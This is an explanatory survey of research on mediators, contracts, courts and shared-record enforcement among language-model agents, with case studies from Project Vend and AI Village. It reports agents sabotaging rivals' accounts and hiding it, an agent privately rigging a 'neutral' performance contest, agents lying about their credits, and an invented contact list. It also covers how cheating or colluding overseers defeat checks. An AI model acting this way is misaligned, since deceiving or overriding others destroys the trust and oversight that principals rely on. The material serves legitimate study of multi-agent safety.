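A *mediator* is an arbiter that publishes its rule in advance and acts on behalf of the agents who choose to delegate a move to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz set out the theory in 2009.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the workers get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both workers if both delegate to it, and defects for the one that delegates if the other does not. One worker's payoffs are then as follows.

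| | The other delegates | The other cooperates directly | The other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| This worker delegates | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| This worker cooperates directly | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| This worker defects directly | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If one worker delegates, the other gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating directly. Delegating is therefore the best reply to delegating, and the two workers end up cooperating. A worker gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting, whatever the other does.

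A worker that has delegated to the mediator can no longer defect, so the mediator fines nobody and does not have to find out afterwards who cheated. But it does not guarantee cooperation. If both workers defect directly, neither gains by switching to the mediator alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

A mediator also serves the agents that use it, and these may not be the people the system is meant to serve. If the two workers were sellers deciding whether to keep prices high, the same rule would sustain their cartel.

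### Tests on language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mediation with three other institutions. They proved that all four can in principle sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, although one of the two versions of reputation they tested needs a weaker definition of equilibrium. They then had six language models play four games in which individual and group interests conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma. They instructed every agent to maximise its own points.

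On this scale, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more points gradually replaced those that earned fewer.

| Institution | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
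| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The contracts in these games took effect automatically, unlike the caterer's contract. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two workers could agree that anyone who defects on a cooperating partner pays that partner 3. Defecting on a cooperator would then yield 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector would yield 3 instead of 0, so cooperating would be the better choice whatever the partner does.

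The agents designed the mediators themselves by each proposing a rule and then voting on which one to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed rules. Mediation scored lower than contracts because two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, did not consistently delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.24 under mediation, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86.

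Reputation was harder for the models to use. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so they gained little from cooperating. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate, whereas a reputation system requires each agent to interpret its partner's history. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of each institution.

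### Eighteen traders under eight sets of rules

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a larger market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Six agents specialise in each of three goods. Making a unit costs an agent 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods is worth 3. An agent that makes two units and swaps each for a unit of another good therefore gains 4.

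There is no money, and agents can trade only with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. All agents can exchange messages. The researchers planted programs that always defect: four in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, when they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

The table shows the average gain of the original agents under each set of rules.

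| Institution | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Guarantees the swap if both traders delegate | 359 | 1556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents can cut links to defectors and request new ones | 339 | 1352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents that often defect or stop trading | 318 | 1288 |
| Talk alone | Agents can only exchange messages | 318 | 1209 |
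| Contracts | A trader that breaks a signed contract pays 6 | 271 | 1130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 1105 |
| Court | Filing a complaint costs 1; a guilty trader pays 5, and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another anonymously | 189 | 685 |

Mediation was free, and 57.8% of trades went through it. Ng and Shen adapted the regulator from the public rulebook tested on pricing agents. It did only slightly better than talk but spread the gains most evenly.

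Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone, although contracts had ranked first in CoopEval. Each contract required a proposal, a review and a signature, and agents rejected many proposals or let them lapse. Agents breached 21.3% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty. CoopEval's contracts were much easier to sign because they covered a single simple game.

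These results come from a single model and one run per set of rules. A second run with mediation, in which language models with simple instructions to cause harm replaced the fixed defectors, gives some idea of the uncertainty. The honest agents' total rose by 217 to 1773, and that rise is larger than mediation's lead of 204 over second place. Ng and Shen think the clumsy saboteurs helped by giving others more chances to trade. The agents' instructions also described delegation as their strongest tool against defection, which may have increased its use. The court and the sanctions finished further behind, at 357 and 524 below talk alone.

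### Why the court and the sanctions did worse than talk

Ng and Shen blame the failure of sanctions on *second-order free-riding*, which means leaving others to pay for punishing rule-breakers. Suppose a defector has eight trading partners, and a sanction that costs 1 would stop it from cheating the next partner out of 3. The group gains if any partner pays for the sanction, but each has only a one-in-eight chance of being the next victim. A partner's own expected gain from paying is therefore about 0.4, less than the sanction costs, so it does better to wait for another to act.

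*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games in which agents could contribute to a shared fund and pay to punish others. According to Ng and Shen's summary, contribution rates were 69–94% for traditional language models and 27–63% for models trained to reason at length, which explicitly reasoned towards free-riding. Ng and Shen credit the paper with predicting that agents would also avoid paying for punishment.

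Later results suggest that long reasoning is not the only cause. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without long reasoning, such as Qwen3-30B, also defected consistently in single-round games with no institution. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of these games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that newer models learn to defect because developers train them on text produced by reasoning models. An operator therefore cannot expect to restore cooperation just by turning reasoning off.

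Free-riding explains why sanctions might fail to help, but not why they did harm. If no agent had used them, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone. Yet the markets with sanctions and with a court were both far behind the talk-only market in the first 50 rounds, before any planted defectors arrived.

Punishment itself may be one reason agents gained less with sanctions than with talk alone. A sanction of 1 destroys 4 in total, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. In the first 50 rounds, the average agent gained 129 less with sanctions. To account for that whole difference, the 18 agents would have had to impose about 580 such sanctions, or nearly 12 a round. That much punishment would be hard to reconcile with the explanation that agents left punishment to others.

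The court presents a similar puzzle. A victim that wins gains 2 after the filing fee, while a complainant that loses is down 3, because a false or invalid complaint brings a further fine of 2. Filing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 60%. A real victim should nearly always have won, because the adjudicator consulted a public record of trades. Yet Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from filing, and that defectors rarely faced a complaint. If so, the agents were more cautious than their payoffs justified. The few complaints they did file also cannot explain the gap, since each destroys only 3 and it would have taken more than 13 complaints a round.

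More likely, the agents traded less or on worse terms. An agent that could lose 3 to an anonymous sanction or 5 in court might have hesitated to deal with strangers. The longer instructions may also have distracted the model, or these two runs may have gone badly by chance. Counting sanctions, complaints and completed trades over repeated runs would help separate these explanations.

### False claims that a mediator cannot stop

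Ng and Shen also tried to defeat the mediator with fraud. They gave language models the goal of reducing honest agents' gains and tested six versions of the instructions. The planted agents still defected on every trade, but they could now choose what to say.

Generic lies did little damage because honest agents could check them against the public record. In the sixth version, attackers had instructions to cite a real trade and add an accusation that nobody could check. For example, an attacker would tell a trader that its regular partner had honoured their last swap but was saving its best terms for somebody else. The attackers also made attractive offers they never intended to honour.

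Together these tactics reduced the honest agents' total by 13.3%, from 1556 to 1350. In rounds 51–100, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than they had with the simple defectors present. The mediator could guarantee a swap once two traders agreed, but it could not help if false accusations kept them from agreeing. The market still did better than it had with talk alone and simple defectors.

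### What contracts cannot cover

A mediator can guarantee a swap of goods because software can check whether both sides have delivered, but many duties are harder to check. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that this difficulty limits what institutions can achieve with self-interested agents.

The argument rests on *incomplete contracts*, meaning contracts that cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter. A rule can depend only on facts that somebody can observe and verify, so it has to treat situations alike when those facts are the same, even if the situations call for different actions. Huang and colleagues then assume that, under every available rule, there is some chance of a situation where the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium. Self-interested agents will therefore fall short of the best outcome on average, whichever available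 rule the designer picks.

Suppose two agents write software together under a contract that requires both to deliver their code. Careful testing lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 and raises each agent's payoff by 2, but nobody can verify that it was done. An agent that tests therefore has a net loss of 1, so a self-interested agent skips the tests. If both skip them, each gets 0 instead of the 1 each would get if both tested. An agent that valued its partner's gain at more than half its own would test anyway. Huang and colleagues prove that prosocial agents, which give weight to others' welfare, avoid this loss if that weight is large enough.

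The argument's main weakness is that the shortfall follows almost directly from the assumption that every available rule sometimes fails to make the best outcome an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues accept that the result does not hold where contracts can cover everything, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* limits the claim to "common" mechanisms. The size of the shortfall in practice depends on how much of the work an overseer can check, so better auditing can reduce it.

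Their experiments measure the gap in a prisoner's dilemma where agents also choose between high and low effort. Contracts could depend on whether an agent cooperated but not on its effort. The table shows average efficiency across five models, where 100% means the agents always reached the best joint outcome.

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
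| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| No added goal | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time but often skimped on effort, which the contract could not cover. When the game had no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results fit the theory.

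The agents in the middle row, which had no added goal, came close to the best outcome once they had a contract, even when nobody enforced it. This complicates the conclusion that developers have to build prosocial agents, because much of the gap in this experiment comes from telling agents to be selfish. A company whose agents work together could avoid most of that gap by leaving the instruction out, but a platform that admits other people's agents does not control their instructions.

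Prosocial agents also have two drawbacks. First, Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent among them can cause a collapse and profit from it. Second, the group whose welfare an agent promotes may not include the principal. Two prosocial sellers would keep prices high for each other's sake, and a prosocial checker might approve a worker's bad report.

### Arbiters that are honest by construction

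The experimenters made every arbiter in these experiments honest. In CoopEval, the mediator follows the published rule, and software carries out the payments in the contracts. In the marketplace, the program that runs the simulation also controls the mediator and the regulator, and the court judges complaints using an accurate record. None of these arbiters receives a payoff that depends on its decisions, so the total of 1556 measures the value of mediation when nobody can bribe the mediator.

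A dishonest mediator could be especially harmful because agents hand it control of their moves. In the worked example, a mediator that cooperated for one delegating worker and defected for the other would leave the first with 0, less than it could get by defecting directly.

Attackers can also target the rule that a mediator follows. Ng and Shen's attackers had instructions to vote for rules that gave traders less protection. But the traders chose their mediator in round 1 and the first attackers arrived in round 51, so the experiment did not really test this kind of attack.

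## Conflict with no arbiter, an honest one and a cheating one

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which agents with conflicting orders had no arbiter. Three months later, a team from CoordX, which makes software for keeping shared records, published experiments in which the arbiter cheated.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite a program on a machine they shared. Each copy had to use a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None of them knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for every model it tested.

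All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were only following their own orders. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds: *force*, in which one agent locked the others out; *passivity*, in which all but one agent gave up; and *truce*, in which all the agents agreed to a settlement.

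Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Anthropic says the older models escalated because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic found that more capable models were not consistently more cooperative, and that they could use force faster. In many of the successful truces, across models, the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders, removed their harmful code, apologised and asked for a person to step in. That request was sensible, because the agents could not find out from the shared machine which language was really wanted.

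In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. In the episode Anthropic describes, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. Its private reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and gave up on their users' orders.

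The contest stopped the fighting, so even a biased procedure can reduce conflict. But the agent that shaped the procedure wanted a particular result, and the losing agents' users had no say. If one of those users needed a certain programming language to match the rest of their software, a performance test would not have measured what mattered to them.

### A town with laws that nobody enforces

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more ways to settle their differences. Ten agents live for 15 days in a simulated town with a constitution, a town hall and a police station. They constantly lose energy, need credits to recharge, and die if their energy runs out. A proposal becomes law with 70% of the vote. Each agent has more than 120 tools. Most are for ordinary activities such as moving, talking and voting, but a few are for punching, stealing and setting fire to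 buildings. The rules forbid these crimes, and agents can report them at the police station, but the reports have no effect.

The team ran five such towns with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table combines their survival figures with the crime counts in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
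|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini town had hardly any violence, but its agents died within a week because they neglected to keep themselves alive. These figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcome, but they do not treat the results as a ranking of models.

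The Claude town had a clean record on the crime tools, but it also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, agents claimed to be out of credits and close to shutting down when the town's ledger showed they had credits to spend. A lie sent to several neighbours is counted once per message, so the 18 messages represent only a handful of incidents.

Corrupt deals mostly failed. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers to pay somebody to harm or pressure a third agent. Across all five towns, only two vote deals held up when the researchers checked them against the records, and in one of these the recipient returned the money. None of the bribes went through, because the payment never arrived or the recipient refunded it or voted the other way. Agents in the Hierarchical Game also broke most of their deals over votes. Without an enforcer, bribers have as much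 trouble as honest traders getting what they were promised.

Some agents retaliated against offenders themselves. One Claude agent committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, but after an arsonist burned down its home in the mixed town, it threatened the arsonist and robbed it twice.

The instructions partly encouraged violence. Every agent had to maintain a score called Influence. The instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, then added that physical violence was a crime. One agent, Anchor, was titled conflict mediator, but its role description included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use "physical confrontations". But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, and Anchor committed very few in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini.

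### Preventing crimes and punishing them

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a smaller version of the town, called CoordX World, to find out what enforcement would change. They did not have the original software, so they worked from the published instructions, rules and logs. Their town has ten agents with the original roles and 39 tools, including four for crimes (punching, intimidation, theft and arson). Each agent takes one turn per game hour, and a run lasts two or three game days. All the agents ran on a version of Grok, which the team chose as the hardest case.

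In CoordX's system, agents act by adding entries to a *shared record*. Each entry is signed by the agent that made it, and a short document called a *type* sets out which entries are valid. Software prevents forbidden actions by checking each action against the type before it takes effect.

The first study had 21 runs, three for each of seven settings. With no enforcement, agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. When the system signed every action but applied no rules, the average was 8.7, well within the range of the unsigned runs. Keeping a record without using it to stop or punish anything therefore made no clear difference. When the type forbade all four crimes, agents committed none, and it blocked 87 attempts, 73 of them by Anchor.

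Four other settings allowed a limited number of each crime, based on multiples of Australian crime rates. No run exceeded its limits. But in one of them, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, so a rule has to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one. One of the three towns with a complete ban still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

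The second study compared prevention with punishment. The team first made crime more rewarding, choosing the smallest reward that produced at least ten crimes a day in trial runs. The crime totals are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents would offend elsewhere, and only the differences between settings are informative. A victim or witness could now report a crime at the police station, and an upheld report led to a sanction. In one setting, reports relied on witnesses and succeeded about as often as police cases do in New South Wales, which for a punch was 30% of the time. In another, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The table gives totals for five runs of each setting.

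| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime was higher with punishment than with no enforcement, but this is weak evidence that punishment causes crime. Results varied widely under the same rules. With proof from the record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123. The whole increase came from one agent, Anchor, while the other nine committed fewer crimes than before. Agents reported only 16% of crimes in the witness setting and 4% in the record setting, because reporting required going to the police station, so most crimes carried no penalty.

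Reporting a crime did not protect the reporting agent. After upheld reports, offenders committed 28 crimes in the witness setting and 33 in the record setting against the agents that had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, but the counts alone do not establish a wish for revenge, because Anchor attacked its neighbours constantly. Those crimes were 10% and 13% of the totals, and an offender choosing victims at random would direct about 11% of its attacks at any one of the other nine agents. Comparing attacks on the same agents before and after they filed a report would be a better test.

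In the third study, agents could report a crime from anywhere. The study tested two punishment settings, one using the record as proof and the other using witnesses, with five runs of two game days each. The share of crimes reported rose to about a third in both. The record proved 36 of 39 reports, and the other three did not match any crime. Witness evidence proved 21 of 50 reports. Agents committed 118 crimes in the record setting and 154 in the witness setting, and the record setting had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs.

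Certain proof may have deterred some agents, since those other than Anchor committed 11 crimes in the record setting and 28 in the witness setting. But the instructions in the record setting also stated that a reported crime was always proven, while those in the witness setting stated only that it might be. The experiment cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of being told about it.

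Sanctions did not stop Anchor, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Agents act once an hour, so a sanctioned agent typically offended again on its next turn. The same agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time to reoffend.

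### What a crime costs the offender

A simple calculation shows that the sanctions were too weak to deter even an agent that cared about them. Intimidating somebody raised the offender's Influence by 80, and an upheld report cost it 210. The expected cost of one act of intimidation is

chance of a report × chance of proof × penalty.

With proof from the record, this comes to 0.33 × 1 × 210, or about 69. With proof from witnesses, which succeeded 48.6% of the time for intimidation, it comes to 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34. The offender therefore gained on average in both settings, by about 11 points in the record setting and 46 in the witness setting.

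The principal could make crime unprofitable by raising any of the three numbers. With certain proof and a penalty of 210, agents would need to report more than 38% of crimes, only slightly more than they did. At the actual reporting rate, a penalty above 242 would be enough. With witness evidence, agents would have to report over 78% of crimes, or the penalty would have to be about 500.

A larger penalty probably would not have stopped Anchor. In six pairs of runs in the second study, the team compared towns where Influence had an effect with towns where it had none. Crime was lower without the effect in three pairs and higher in the other three, so the agents do not seem to have committed crimes mainly for the reward. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its role called for, so a sanction that left its role description unchanged gave it little reason to stop.

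An agent's owner can rewrite such a role description, but other parties that deal with the agent cannot. They can protect themselves only by limiting what the agent can do to them, so on the shared record they depend on whoever decides which actions are valid.

### A host that polices its own agents

In the first three studies, an honest program made that decision. The fourth study gave the job to organisations with agents of their own in the town. The team divided the ten agents among three organisations, with three in A, three in B and four in C, including Anchor. The rules forbade all crimes, and agents could report any crime that got through, wherever they were.

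In the *central* settings, C hosted the platform. It ran the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every complaint against that log. This resembles a trading platform whose owner also trades on it. In one version, C did all of this honestly. In the other, C's software cheated in three ways:

- It let C's own agents commit crimes.
- It deleted those crimes from the log.
- Every four game hours, it had one of C's agents falsely accuse an agent of A or B of intimidation.

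In the *shared* settings, each organisation ran its own copy of the checking software. An action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's own approved it. A complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own found and accepted a signed record of the crime. C was honest in one version and tried the same cheats in the other. Each of the four versions had five runs of two game days.

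| | Crimes that took effect | Attempted crimes refused | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | 69 | none made |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | none made |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host worked as well as the shared record. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own side. It upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed but all 55 false accusations, so innocent agents of A and B received 55 sanctions. When C tried to cheat on the shared record, its software approved 79 forbidden actions by its own agents, but A and B refused every one. The false accusations also failed, because the honest organisation that had to confirm them found no crime.

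Protecting an offender did not benefit all of the host's own agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. C's agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints, and the host rejected all 42.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the agents of A and B to stop complaining once they found that complaining was useless, but these agents complained more. On the first day they suffered 11 crimes and filed 3 complaints, and on the second they suffered 21 and filed 24. The team also expected them to strike back, but they attempted only 5 crimes against C's agents under the cheating host, compared with 6 under the honest one. No agent proposed a vote to remove any of C's agents.

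The victims had been told in their instructions that the system refused all crimes, so suffering one was good evidence that something was wrong. But they had also been told that a reported crime would be proven, which encouraged them to keep complaining, and that crime tools would not work, which discouraged them from striking back. Two game days may also be too short for agents to lose faith in an institution. The result therefore shows only that these agents did not work out for themselves that they should stop relying on their instructions.

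### How much depends on the design

The fourth study shows the damage a dishonest host can do, whatever the reason for its dishonesty. It does not show that an AI overseer would choose to favour its own side, because the researchers scripted all of the cheating.

The central comparison also follows largely from the rules. A host that switches off its own checks will let crimes through, and a rule that requires A and B to approve C's actions will stop what A and B refuse. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used these outcomes to check that the experiment worked, and made predictions only about how agents would react. The number 71 reflects how often Anchor chose to attack. With a more peaceful agent in Anchor's place, the cheating host might have had no crimes to hide, although it would still have upheld the 55 false accusations.

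One agent prompted to cause conflict dominates the results of all four studies. Punishment might work better in a population where many agents each offend occasionally, and the drop in crime among the other nine agents is weak evidence that it does. All the agents also ran on a single Grok model, while other models with the same role description had committed few or no crimes in the original town.

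The authors built the system they favour. Two of them designed the CoordX protocol, the software that signs and exchanges the entries, and all three designed its types. They registered their hypotheses before each study, reported every run and published the code and data, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, but they still chose which alternatives to test. The central and shared settings differ in three ways at once: who keeps the log, who checks actions and who judges complaints. A simpler remedy might have dealt with part of the problem. If A and B had kept their own copies of a central log, they could have noticed the deletions. An outside auditor could have rechecked a random sample of complaints, as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

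Even the shared settings had one trusted party, the program that ran the town. It carried out actions only after the organisations approved them, and nobody could bypass it. A real platform may have no such neutral program. If C owned the server the agents worked on, it could change something there directly, without submitting an entry for the others to check. The agents in the study had no way to attack the software, and the company has not yet published its security analysis.

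The rules also covered only actions that a program can recognise. Agents could still use permitted messages to mislead one another or agree to act against a third agent. The false claims of poverty in the Claude town would have passed such a check, because each was an ordinary message. The type removed four of the town's 39 tools, and the team did not measure whether a ban could also hinder useful work.

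### Disputes that a shared record cannot settle

A record that everyone checks can establish who did what, but not always who should get their way. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes a system in which a rule determines whether each entry is valid using only the earlier entries it builds on or cites. Later entries therefore cannot change the result, and when two agents act from the same point in the record, both entries may be valid. The record then shows the conflict but does not resolve it.

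Such a record could have made Anthropic's turf war less destructive. If every command had gone through the record, a rule could have forbidden agents from disabling one another's accounts. But each agent's version of the program might still have been valid, and somebody would still have had to choose a language.

Deadlines raise a similar problem, because the rules have no access to a clock. One of CoordX's example types handles a call for bids by naming a timekeeper, who signs an entry closing the bidding and listing the offers received. The lowest listed offer wins. Everybody can see who closed the bidding and check which listed offer was the lowest. But the timekeeper is an overseer with discretion, which the system was designed to do without. A timekeeper with a favourite could close early, or leave out a lower offer and claim that it came too late.

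### If the organisations that check the record collude

The fourth study had one dishonest organisation and two honest ones. If B secretly sided with C, one of C's agents would still need A's approval to attack one of A's agents, so A could stop the attack alone. The rule protects A against forbidden actions even if every other organisation is dishonest.

False accusations are more dangerous. A has no say when one of its own agents is accused, so B and C decide the case. In the experiment, C's software only claimed to have found the crime. If B's software made the same claim and nobody asked for evidence, an innocent agent would be sanctioned.

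Because the entries are signed, B and C cannot produce a genuine entry for a crime that A's agent never committed, unless they have stolen the means to sign in its name. The false accusation fails if whoever imposes the sanction demands the signed entry and checks it independently. The entry is then hard evidence, which in the economic models an overseer can hide but not invent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues intend their system to work like this, with each party checking the entries it holds and accepting nothing merely because of who claims it.

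An organisation could still hide evidence. Suppose the organisations cannot prevent a harm and have to punish it afterwards. Under the experiment's rule, a complaint against one of C's agents would succeed only if both A and B confirmed it, so to protect C, B could make the complaint fail by claiming to have found nothing. A would still have its own copy of the signed entry, which it could take to a court or to its own principal.

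Requiring everyone's approval also lets any single organisation block the others. C's software could have refused to let A's agents work or recharge until they died, or C could have demanded payment for its approval. The study did not test this, because the scripted cheat judged the actions of A and B honestly. The other organisations could have worked out that the refusals were wrong, but the actions would still have been blocked.

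Requiring fewer approvals reduces this danger but makes collusion easier. With three organisations, each action has two checkers. If one approval were enough, B alone could approve any attack by C on A. With five organisations, each action has four checkers, and the rule could require three approvals. It would then take two dishonest checkers to block a valid action and three to approve a forbidden one. But the victim would lose its veto, because the other three checkers could approve an action without it.

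A different approach is to limit what colluders are allowed to do. *GUARDTs* (2026) proposes a system in which participants can pass on only permissions they already have, so colluding participants cannot gain powers that none of them held. They can still misuse the powers they were given. If B may approve payments and C may request them, together they can empty an account without exceeding their permissions. Whoever grants permissions therefore has to consider what each combination of participants could do.

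Colluders can also write the record's rules before the record exists. In CoordX's system, each organisation can read a type's rules before joining, and nobody can change them afterwards, because an altered type counts as a new one. This protects an organisation that has the expertise to spot a slanted rule and is free to refuse it. An organisation that has to join to stay in business may be no better off than the two agents that agreed to a contest on measures that favoured Rust.

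## What running systems show

Few companies have published detailed accounts of one AI agent overseeing another in real work. In the public cases, nobody varied what the overseer stood to gain, so the reason for a bad decision is harder to establish than in an experiment.

### An AI manager in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives the fullest account. The manager, Seymour Cash, was added partly to stop the shop agent, Claudius, from handing out so many discounts and free items. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared chat channel. Cash also told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that no item could sell at a margin below 50%.

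Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. The company had also switched to newer models, given Claudius better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

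Nothing suggests that Cash was lenient to serve interests of its own. The money went to customers, and Cash had no known stake in refunds. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the leniency was a bias that favoured customers regardless of what Cash stood to gain. The targets may also have contributed, because a heavily discounted sale breaks a target of no sales at a loss, while a later refund might not count against it. If that is why refunds replaced discounts, the instructions were at fault.

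Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Stricter instructions eventually stopped some of this behaviour.

Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, whose reporter describes the result in an article carried by To Vima. At first Cash ended a giveaway, and Claudius began refusing price cuts. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed on the news, Cash mistakenly accepted it after some discussion, and everything in the shop became free. A manager with reason to keep its post, like the paid managers in the Hierarchical Game, would have had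 a motive to challenge the minutes.

Andon Labs, the start-up that built these shops with Anthropic, has since put AI managers in charge of people. Its agent Luna hired two workers for a store in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, which limits what Luna's mistakes can cost them. In Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove (Willison, 2026). Nobody gained from the order, so it looks like a plain error. The store and the café have both struggled to make a profit, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

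### Arbiters and chief executives in teams of agents

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. All the agents had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new.

The team, running on the model Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the team and 3 for the solo agents, but these rates overstate the team's advantage. Anthropic had told the solo agents to look in the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using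 both would find more than using either alone.

How much the arbiter contributed is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't report how many finds the arbiter rejected, how often it was wrong, or how a team without one would have done. The arbiter also had no known stake in its rulings.

Anthropic tested a weaker form of authority on groups of AI agents building games. One version of the instructions named an agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Another specified which teams to form, and a third only told the agents to form teams and work together. The choice of version made little difference, and the agents built bad games under all three.

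The model mattered more. In teams of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but left most unfinished, while newer models completed most of theirs. Anthropic's figures for completed changes average the three versions of the instructions, so a modest effect from having a chief executive might not show up. By Anthropic's description, the chief executive also had no power to fine or reward anyone. The result suggests that a title alone does little for coordination, but it doesn't show whether an AI chief executive would act in its own interest.

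Agents can fail to check each other's work even when none of them has a private goal. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes a review of the AI Village, a project where agents running on different models share a group chat and work towards assigned goals. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent accepted that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours.

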